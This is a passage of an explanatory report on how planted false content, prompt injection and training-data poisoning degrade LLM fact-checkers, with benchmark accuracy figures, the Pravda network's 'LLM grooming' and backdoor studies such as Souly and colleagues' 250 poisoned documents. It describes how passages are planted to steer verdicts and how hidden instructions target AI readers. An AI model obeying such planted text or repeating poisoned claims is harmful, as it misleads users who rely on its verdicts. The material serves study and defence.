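# Poisoned content and the reliability of automated fact-checking by language models

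## What automated fact-checking is and how its sources can be poisoned

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to decide whether a claim is true, usually by finding evidence and comparing the claim with it. Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel formally defined the task in 2014, and researchers at first built dedicated systems for it, mostly intended for journalists. People now also paste rumours and headlines into general chatbots built on large language models and ask whether they are true. Both kinds of system depend on text that other people wrote. Their models learn from some of it in training, and the systems often retrieve more when checking a claim. Some of that text is wrong, and some was written only in the hope that a machine would read it. Poisoned content is false or misleading material that someone has planted where a model will train on it or retrieve it.

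### One claim, from selection to verdict

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark, a set of test cases with agreed answers. It pairs each of 1,535 climate claims from the web with five sentences from Wikipedia. One claim is "Tuvalu sea level isn't rising", and the agreed answer is that the evidence refutes it. One sentence behind that answer, which *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) reprints, is about perigean spring tides, which lift the sea at Tuvalu above a normal high tide. A temporary tide is weak evidence about a long-term trend, so the benchmark gives the right answer on rather poor grounds, as automated systems also do.

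*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Claim detection comes first because much of what people write is too vague to check against evidence. Diggelmann and colleagues collected more than 3,000 candidate sentences, half from scientifically informed sites and half from sceptical ones, and asked climate scientists which were checkable. The scientists rejected about half, including a self-contradictory claim that climate change had made the sea at Sydney Harbour rise by "approximately 0.0 cm".

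The system then turns the claim into search queries. Diggelmann and colleagues extracted the names in each claim and looked up matching Wikipedia articles. Newer systems have a language model write the queries. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on fact-checkers, used the open-source tool Loki, which breaks a claim into the fewest questions needed to settle it. For Tuvalu, one question might be whether the sea there has risen over recent decades.

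The queries go to a search component called the retriever. It scores the passages in the knowledge base, the collection of documents the system draws its evidence from (for a chatbot with search, the indexed web), and returns the k highest-scoring passages, the "top k", where k is often five or ten. The score measures shared words or closeness of meaning, not truth, so a false passage about the sea at Tuvalu can score as high as a true one.

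A model then compares the retrieved passages with the claim and returns a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information. A verdict of not enough information counts as an abstention, as does a refusal to answer. *CLIMATE-FEVER* adds a fourth label, "disputed", for claims with evidence on both sides, and 153 of its claims have this label. Most systems don't have it and must give claims with conflicting evidence one of the usual three verdicts. Finally, the system writes a short justification, which is often the only part of the process that a reader sees.

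Wu and colleagues tested the Tuvalu claim after adding one false passage to an offline copy of the knowledge base. The passage cited a fabricated leaked ministry report of stable sea levels. The retriever ranked it third, and all three models received it along with genuine passages. LLaMA 3.3-70B accepted the report, which changed the outcome. GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report in their justifications but followed the genuine evidence.

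### Three designs

The simplest design omits retrieval. The model receives the claim and answers from what it learned in training. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested models this way on claims the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, supplying only the claim and the name of whoever made it. This method is fast and inexpensive to run, but the model's training data ends at some date, and the answer comes with no document that a reader could inspect.

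The Tuvalu example used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents fetched for the question as well as from its training. The risk of poisoning depends largely on who controls those documents. DeVerna and colleagues built a closed knowledge base of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim. To poison that system's sources, an outsider would have to get a text into the collection. A system that searches the live web covers far more topics, including very recent news, but anyone can publish a page that it might retrieve.

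An agent writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The agent in *RW-Post* (2026) makes a plan, gathers text and images, selects the useful evidence and gives a verdict with a confidence score. If its confidence is low, it repeats the process. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that works for up to eight rounds and has four tools, including two search engines for scholarly papers and one that runs code to check claims involving calculation. Some systems combine designs. The one in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) answers from memory when the model is certain and consistent, and searches otherwise.

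Each extra search an agent makes is another chance to pick up planted text, even though being able to keep looking might seem to make it harder to fool. When Wu and colleagues let an agent write its own queries, it still retrieved at least 98% of the passages they had planted. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey of the field, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) add that things can also go wrong in an agent's planning, tools and memory.

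### The assumption of an honest library

For years, researchers in the field assumed that the knowledge base could be trusted. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark that set the pattern. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia, then used the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A system had to return the label and, unless it chose "not enough information", the sentences that justified it. The baseline system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to provide the right sentences. The guidelines warned the claim writers that some of the source text might be inaccurate and added, "It is not your job to fact check the information." Thorne and colleagues also avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia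 is not the only source worth considering. "Supported" in FEVER means supported by Wikipedia, but this qualification is easy to lose when people use a system to find out what is true. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states the usual assumption that evidence documents count as factual and so have to be trustworthy. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, dropped this assumption and added machine-written false documents to the evidence. In 2023, Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz published a taxonomy of ways to manipulate evidence.

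### Where false material gets in

Training data is the earliest point at which poisoned content can enter. A model later reproduces what it learned from that data without a link to any source. Training data also matters in retrieval systems, because it affects how the model interprets the passages it is given.

Researchers have studied the knowledge base or web index more than any other entry point for poisoned content. Wikipedia, which FEVER and several later benchmarks use, shows that a respected collection can be wrong for a long time. Du and colleagues point to the Croatian edition, which had a nationalist bias for at least ten years, and to employees of a medical device company who edited articles to favor treatments that used its product. News is even harder to rely on, since the first reports of an event may repeat the falsehood being checked. On some topics, there is little reliable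 material to retrieve (a data void). A collection's size does not protect it either. Five planted passages made up less than a millionth of the 5.4 million in Wu and colleagues' largest knowledge base, but the retriever looks only for the passages closest to the claim, so the number of other passages hardly matters.

The last route for an attack is the text the user submits, which may be a single claim or a whole article pasted in for checking. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that reword a claim so that the system searches for different evidence, without changing the knowledge base. Pasted text can also contain commands, which the model receives in the same stream of words as its real instructions.

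### Planted, mistaken, invented, injected

An automated fact-checker could reach a wrong verdict on Tuvalu in several ways that look alike from outside. The invented ministry report is poisoned content, because someone wrote it to change a machine's verdict. A sincere blog post about a few years of steady tide readings would be misleading content, which is false, partial or slanted material that nobody planted for the model. A model with no documents at all might hallucinate, for example by citing a survey of Tuvalu that never took place. Prompt injection works by giving the model instructions, such as a hidden line on a web page telling any AI system to mark the claim as supported.

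*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) grades false documents by intent, from rumour, which nobody designed to fool people, through satire and ordinary disinformation to "botbait", which is aimed at AI agents. One example of botbait is a kind of fake listing on online marketplaces that warns human shoppers to stay away but deceives automated buyers. A fact-checker may reach the same verdict whether a false passage is botbait or an honest mistake. Intent matters more for prevention, because an attacker, unlike a mistaken blogger, can study a defence and adapt to it.

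Schlichtkrull's main argument concerns the difference between prompt injection and what he calls an attack by content, in which the retrieved information is itself the attack. He compares two messages from a website selling airline tickets at £100. The first is an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which a filter trained to spot stray instructions could catch. The second is a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. It contains no instruction for the filter to detect, and it is harmless if the seller means it but fraudulent if he does not. The wording doesn't show which is true, so a person or system has to look for outside evidence about the refund and the seller, which Schlichtkrull points out is fact-checking.

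He also tested 19 models from 2025 or earlier on 60 made-up documents of this sort, covering subjects such as charity appeals, health and finance. Each model played a research agent and decided whether to include each document in a summary for its user. Claude Sonnet 4 included them least often, in 61.7% of cases, and three models included them in 98.3%. A model that included every document, true or false, would score 100%, so the figures reflect both poor judgment and a low bar for inclusion.

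Wu and colleagues compared planted instructions with planted false statements more directly. They planted five passages for each of 100 claims from *CLIMATE-FEVER* and had GPT-4o judge each claim from ten retrieved passages. Passages containing an instruction produced the attacker's verdict on 11% of claims, compared with 67% for passages that only made false statements. The comparison was a little uneven because the false statements had been repeatedly rewritten and the instructions had not, but with a single attempt at each false passage the rate was still 59%. For this model at least, false statements worked much better than instructions, so a defence that looks only for instructions would miss the more effective attack.

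### How to read the numbers

Studies of fact-checking report a few measures. In the table, precision is how often a particular verdict is correct when it is given, and recall is how often that verdict is given when it is correct.

| Measure | Formula | Small case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all claims | 536 ÷ 1,382 = 0.39 |
| F1 for one verdict | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | precision 0.5, recall 1.0: F1 = 0.67 |
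| Macro F1 | sum of the F1 scores ÷ number of verdicts | (0.48 + 0.42 + 0.19) ÷ 3 = 0.36 |
| Attack success rate | targeted claims that get the attacker's verdict ÷ targeted claims | 81 ÷ 100 = 0.81 |
| Retrieval recall at k | relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | true posts treated as false ÷ all true posts | 19 ÷ 950 = 0.02 |
| False negative rate | false posts treated as true ÷ all false posts | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.20 |

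Accuracy misleads when one verdict is much more common than the others. Diggelmann and colleagues trained a system on FEVER and tested it on their own 1,382 undisputed claims. It got 39% right. Answering "supported" every time would have got 47% right, because 655 of the claims carry that label. Macro F1 gives each verdict equal weight and ranks the two more sensibly, with 0.36 for the trained system and 0.21 for always answering "supported". Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model. Studies also differ in what they average. DeVerna and colleagues use PolitiFact's six ratings and leave out abstentions, so their macro F1 is not on the same scale as one computed over three verdicts.

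Attack success rate can understate how often an attack prevents a correct verdict. The 81 in the table is GPT-4o's result on 100 FEVER claims, all of which it had judged correctly on clean evidence. Wu and colleagues planted five passages for each claim, and the retriever returned five. The model abstained on ten more claims, which Wu and colleagues count as failures of the attack. Abstaining may well be reasonable when the evidence conflicts, but it left only nine correct verdicts. If the attacker's goal were only to stop the fact-checker from refuting a claim, the attack would have succeeded on 91.

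Retrieval recall can be measured for planted passages as well as for genuine evidence. The Tuvalu run had one planted passage, ranked third, so recall for planted text was 1 at k = 10 and would have been 0 at k = 2. High recall for planted passages means only that they reached the model.

In content moderation, where a verdict decides what happens to a post, a false positive is a true post treated as false, and a false negative is a false post treated as true. The cases in the table describe an imaginary batch of 1,000 posts, 50 of them false. Even with a false positive rate of only 2%, the system flags 19 of the 950 true posts. It also flags 40 of the false ones, so about a third of the 59 posts it flags are true.

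## How accurate models are when nobody has tampered with the evidence

Wu and colleagues' attack used FEVER claims that GPT-4o could already judge correctly. An ordinary batch of claims is harder, and models get many of them wrong even with no attacker involved. Anyone measuring the damage from a planted page needs to know how many claims the models get wrong without it.

### Political claims

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* is a plain-language summary of the PolitiFact study by DeVerna and colleagues. The study tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025, made by OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings (true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire", which means false and ridiculous) or answer that it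 lacked enough information. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models, first without added evidence and then when given the six PolitiFact summaries closest to the claim.

| Model | On its own | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
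| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The nine standard models, working from memory, scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Answering "false" every time would score only 0.08 on this measure. But PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the claims false, so answering that way would get 31% of them right, compared with 27% for GPT-4o.

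Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did slightly better. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by 0.12 and DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.06, while o3-mini gained 0.01 and Google's reasoning model lost 0.03. The average gain of 0.06 that DeVerna and colleagues report appears to cover only the three models that improved. Including the fourth would lower it to about 0.04.

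Web search greatly improved the accuracy of OpenAI's models but did not improve that of Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may have made little use of its search results. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Much of its gain probably came from finding an already published verdict, which would not exist for a new rumour. NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources that OpenAI's search models cited as "generally credible", although the mix leaned to the political left.

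The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so a model could do well by finding the matching entry and copying its label. The experiment therefore shows that models follow good evidence when they have it, but it shows little about whether they can weigh evidence that comes without a verdict. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, often failed even to copy the label. GPT-4o mini did worse with both summaries and live search (0.81) than with summaries alone (0.89).

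### What a true-or-false score would show

Using six ratings lowers scores. A random guess would be right one time in six, compared with one in two for a choice between true and false, and neighbouring ratings are similar in meaning. With search and summaries, GPT-4o recognised only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, and its other scores suggest that it called nearly all the rest "false". These errors lower its scores on two of the six ratings, but they would not mislead a reader who only wanted to know whether to believe the claim.

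DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test by Hoes and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when choosing between true and false. On the six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for true claims to 47% for mostly true ones.

A high overall score on a two-way test can hide poor performance on true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini, a small 2026 model, on 2,159 PolitiFact claims grouped into true and false, with no half-true claims. Macro F1 was 0.698. The model correctly identified 92.3% of the false claims but only 52.2% of the true ones, even though the researchers had chosen the cut-off using the same verdicts. Overall it was right on about 89% of claims, whereas calling every claim false would have been right on 91%.

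### Claims checked against the web

AVeriTeC, the standard benchmark for checking real claims against web evidence, is closer to ordinary fact-checking than PolitiFact's archive, which is an unusually convenient source. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked, and annotators recorded the evidence for each as questions and answers drawn from the web (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023). One of the four verdicts covers conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Agreement between annotators on the verdicts was 0.619, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so even careful people working from the same evidence disagree fairly often.

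Research teams compete on this benchmark in shared tasks. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 winner scored 63%. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning score of 33.17% in 2025, but systems had not become worse. New rules limited teams to openly available models running on one graphics card, at a minute or less per claim, and no team used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The organisers also changed how they judged evidence. The old method counted the words that a system's evidence shared with the annotator's, so it could penalise a system for answering a question about South African drinking with "7.1 litres" when the annotator had written that the country ranked ninth in Africa. Because of these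 changes, the two scores are not comparable. Neither is a plain accuracy figure, since a correct verdict earns nothing unless the evidence behind it is good enough.

In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave a fact-checking agent written procedures drawn from the handbook of the news agency AFP and tested it on 491 AVeriTeC claims. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, its accuracy was 76.9%, up from 73.9% without the procedures. Always answering "refuted" would have scored about 61% on this part of the benchmark. Macro F1 was only 47.7%, which means the agent did badly on some of the rarer verdicts. Systems in the 2025 shared task had the same weakness. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note that none of them scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or with conflicting evidence. A fact-checker should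 hesitate in these cases, and an attacker can create them by adding a false document to a set of true ones.

Accuracy was lower on the open web. Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 199 more recent claims, some with images, and let it search Google but excluded pages published after each claim. The agent got 62.9% right with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, and 60.1% with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

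The agent without AFP's procedures accepted a claim that the American judge Amy Coney Barrett had said she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. It had found that she held up a blank notepad at her confirmation hearing, and took this as proof of the quotation. The procedures fixed that error but caused another. The agreed answer for a claim that 52% of Nigerians lived in urban areas was "supported", but the agent with the procedures abstained because the estimate it found, 53.52%, was for 2022 rather than 2020.

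### Finding the evidence and using it

Most researchers attribute these errors to retrieval, with good reason. Usmanova and colleagues tested one model on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 38.1% right with a single search, 47.6% when it could search again, and 87.3% when given the annotators' evidence. The sample is small, but Chen and colleagues cite a similar gap from earlier work, with 54.2–72.8% for automatic retrieval and more than 81.6% for the annotators' evidence.

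Pavlíček and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, a small open model, on 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. In one condition, the knowledge base held almost nothing except the right evidence, and a single search retrieved all of it for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The model still got only 81.0% right on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on AVeriTeC. In the other condition, the model had to search all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages, and its accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower. Letting an agent run more searches did not recover the lost accuracy.

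Abstentions explain part of the loss in the easy condition. The system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the system's own safety checks cancelled. One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The model found the sentence stating the opposite and reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A check found no passage supporting this verdict and replaced it with an abstention.

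When the same condition was run twice with identical text, the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, about 7%. Overall accuracy hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. But studies of poisoning count individual verdicts that flip, and in a setup like this one a few percent of verdicts would flip without any poison.

### Stronger models and easier questions

Many of the low figures so far come from small or old models. *SciTrue* (2026), one team's entry in a shared task on scientific claims, combined several models. It scored 96.2 on the development data after the team added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models it tried. The team traced most of the remaining errors to flaws in the benchmark.

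Chatbots with search also do well on fresh news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested them on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC stories in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The multiple-choice format raised these scores somewhat. Models could hardly have known the answers with search switched off, yet they still picked the right one of five options 51–61% of the time, and the best systems scored 11–13% lower when they had to answer in their own words. Retrieval failures accounted for more than 70% of the errors.

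Picking a detail out of a news story is easier than judging a disputed claim, but one part of this study comes close to fact-checking. Suzgun and colleagues altered a fact in the question and left the web unchanged. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A user who pastes in a rumour is usually supplying the same kind of false premise, so 95% accuracy on well-formed questions is a poor guide to the accuracy that user will get.

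### True answers and supported answers

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, reach far more people than any fact-checking system. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 individual factual claims and used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. These figures describe the version of Gemini that Google was using in search that spring.

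The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. Xu and colleagues could not read social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather and school-closure pages also changed between the search and the check. The comparison looks sound, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled judgements. Support was highest on health, at 94.8% of claims. Claims from better sources were not reliably better supported.

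An unsupported claim can still be true. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS, which may well have been right, although none of the pages it cited mentioned this. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that checkers could confirm as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they found false stayed below 2%. Nearly all of the drop came from claims that the checkers could neither confirm nor refute.

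A supported claim can also be false, and this case matters most for poisoning. If an overview faithfully repeats a claim from a planted page and cites the page, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, so a successful attack would leave the 11% unchanged or even lower it. The figure measures how faithfully the system reports its sources, and a perfectly faithful system would repeat their falsehoods too.

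Newer models have not clearly become more faithful to their sources. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often models add unsupported material when given a source document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5–19.2% of cases, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

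### Confidence and language

Errors do less harm if the system flags doubtful answers. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* reports that, on three fact-checking datasets, stated confidence was less well calibrated than a measure built from the model's internal probabilities and the consistency of its reasoning.

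Recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five Chinese models on medical questions, which have settled answers, although answering them is not fact-checking. It measured the chance that a model states more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.869 on a standard set of questions and 0.614 on a specialist set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.542 and 0.408, so on the specialist questions it tended to state more confidence when it was wrong. Confident wording is no more reliable. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15.22% of the answers GPT-4o phrased with strong certainty were incorrect.

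Abstention was also a poor sign that a model lacked the evidence it needed. DeVerna and colleagues checked whether models abstained when the documents they received did not include the matching PolitiFact summary. Models rated about 90% of all claims, often when they should have abstained, and many of the abstentions came when the matching summary was included.

Language affects both accuracy and confidence. In the BBC test, every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often gave different details from the Hindi story. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 checked claims better after translation into English in every language tested except Thai. *Lost in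 Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models on the same questions in English and other languages, and found that confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy outside English. A system that abstains below a fixed level of confidence will therefore tend to abstain too rarely in the languages where it makes the most mistakes.

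## False content in training data

Much of the text that models train on comes from the open web, so someone who wants to change a model's verdicts can try to do so by publishing false content there months or years before a user asks the model to check a claim.

### How a repeated statement becomes an answer

In training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The training process then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, whether or not the passage is true. It is about 4.6 when p is 1% and 0.7 when p is 50%.

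NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a case from June 2026, when Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. Suppose a training set contained ten copies of a sentence about who did it, nine naming Russia and one naming Ukraine. The model would minimize its total penalty by giving Russia a probability of 90% and Ukraine 10%. Eighty more copies of the false sentence would reverse those figures. Real training doesn't follow the counts this closely, because developers remove many duplicates and a model also learns from context. It can learn that one kind of text blames Ukraine and another blames Russia, and its answer then depends partly on which kind the question resembles.

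Repetition can also lead a model to memorise exact wording. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), tested this with a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening sentence, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot tuning, completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, had captured the article at least 17 times in 2023.

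DFRLab could recognise the text only because it already had the article to compare. A model's weights don't record which page contributed what, because each page changes many of them very slightly and later pages change them again. If a user asks for a source, the model generates a reference in the same way it generated the answer, and the reference may be wrong or invented. A checker given a retrieved page can see that RT published it, and a developer can block RT's domain when the question arrives, but neither is possible when the model answers from memory.

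### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of websites named after the Russian word for truth. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the non-profit American Sunlight Project, describes how the network works. All its content is copied. Software takes items from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries or languages. The first five sites published more than 150,000 articles in under three months. By early 2025 there were 97 sites, including one for South Sudan, one for NATO and one for the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

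Few people read the sites, which averaged about 31,000 visits a month in November 2023. They have no search function, the formatting is poor and scrolling is unreliable. The American Sunlight Project concluded that their most likely audience was search-engine crawlers and the software that collects text for training. It named the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk in the hope that language models will train on it or retrieve it.

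The project inferred this intent from the design of the sites, but low-effort automated copying would probably produce clumsy sites whatever its purpose. The project also lists two other motives that could apply at the same time. The operators may want to fill the web so that people and other sites pick the stories up, or to exploit people's tendency to believe claims they have seen several times. The network's history also leaves room for doubt, because the network belongs to a larger group of sites, Portal Kombat, whose oldest members date from 2013, long before anyone was writing for chatbots.

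Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) and many later accounts put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, a figure extrapolated from a small sample taken the following year. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted what each published over 48 hours in January or February 2025, and found an average of 213.4 articles. A single Serbian-language site supplied over half the articles in the sample. Scaling the average up to 97 sites and a full year gives about 3.8 million, which the project reported as "more than 3.6 million". Its press announcement said at least 3 million a year. The true rate may well have been higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But many of the articles are copies of each other, so the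 network produces far fewer separate stories than the total suggests.

NewsGuard went further in March 2025, writing that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". An estimate of how much a network publishes can't support that claim. For a Pravda article to affect what a model says from memory, a crawler has to collect it, the developer has to keep it after filtering, and training on it has to change the model's answers.

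### What reached the models

There is good evidence that crawlers collect the articles. DFRLab found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive holds around 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda articles. Its Llama model stopped training on new text in December 2023, before most of them existed, and developers seldom release large models without chatbot tuning, which hides what a model has memorised. Two other results from the audit suggest that a site's presence in a crawl is a poor predictor of whether a model has learned its content. In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation called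 Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's content. The sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites load normally, and the model reproduced one of those, for a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War, almost word for word.

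A model can pick up a slant from text it can't reproduce, so these tests don't rule out influence. But DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers goes beyond its evidence, and the Doppelgänger result is a reason to be cautious about that prediction.

Some claims from the Pravda network may reach training data through Wikipedia. *"Pravda" Network*, a report by the Finnish company CheckFirst, which worked with DFRLab, found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, with the Russian and Ukrainian editions the most affected. A Wikipedia sentence based on a Pravda article could bring the article's claim into training data, although the link alone would not add the article itself. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots' occasional references to such sites result from grooming. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes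 them to a shortage of reliable pages.

### How many planted documents it takes

Researchers who train their own models can control exactly what the training data contains. Researchers studying poisoning previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of ordinary length, and the number would grow as models did.

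Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters to whether an attack works. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor, so that a model would behave normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt.

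The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a clear success, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The absolute number of poisoned documents also mattered most when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.

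The experiment planted an artificial trigger but did not make a model assert anything false about the world. The trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean text trains the model to respond to it differently. A false statement about the sea level at Tuvalu would have to compete with many true ones, and the number of copies needed would probably grow with the amount of genuine text on the subject. A false claim about something hardly anyone has written about would be more like the trigger.

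This distinction is often overlooked. DFRLab cites the study as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "even very large" models. But the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the model DFRLab tested, and the only compromised answers in the study's main experiment were gibberish. DFRLab also states that full retraining is the only fix once harmful content is in the weights. But in the study's language-switching tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned data into training.

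A model can contain false information without losing the rest of its knowledge. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment that inserted incorrect biomedical facts into a model by directly altering 1.1% of its weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model repeated the errors but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a general test of medical ability could easily have missed the change. An attacker would need access to the model itself to use this method, and the experiment doesn't show how many false web pages would have the same effect.

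### State media and the language of the question

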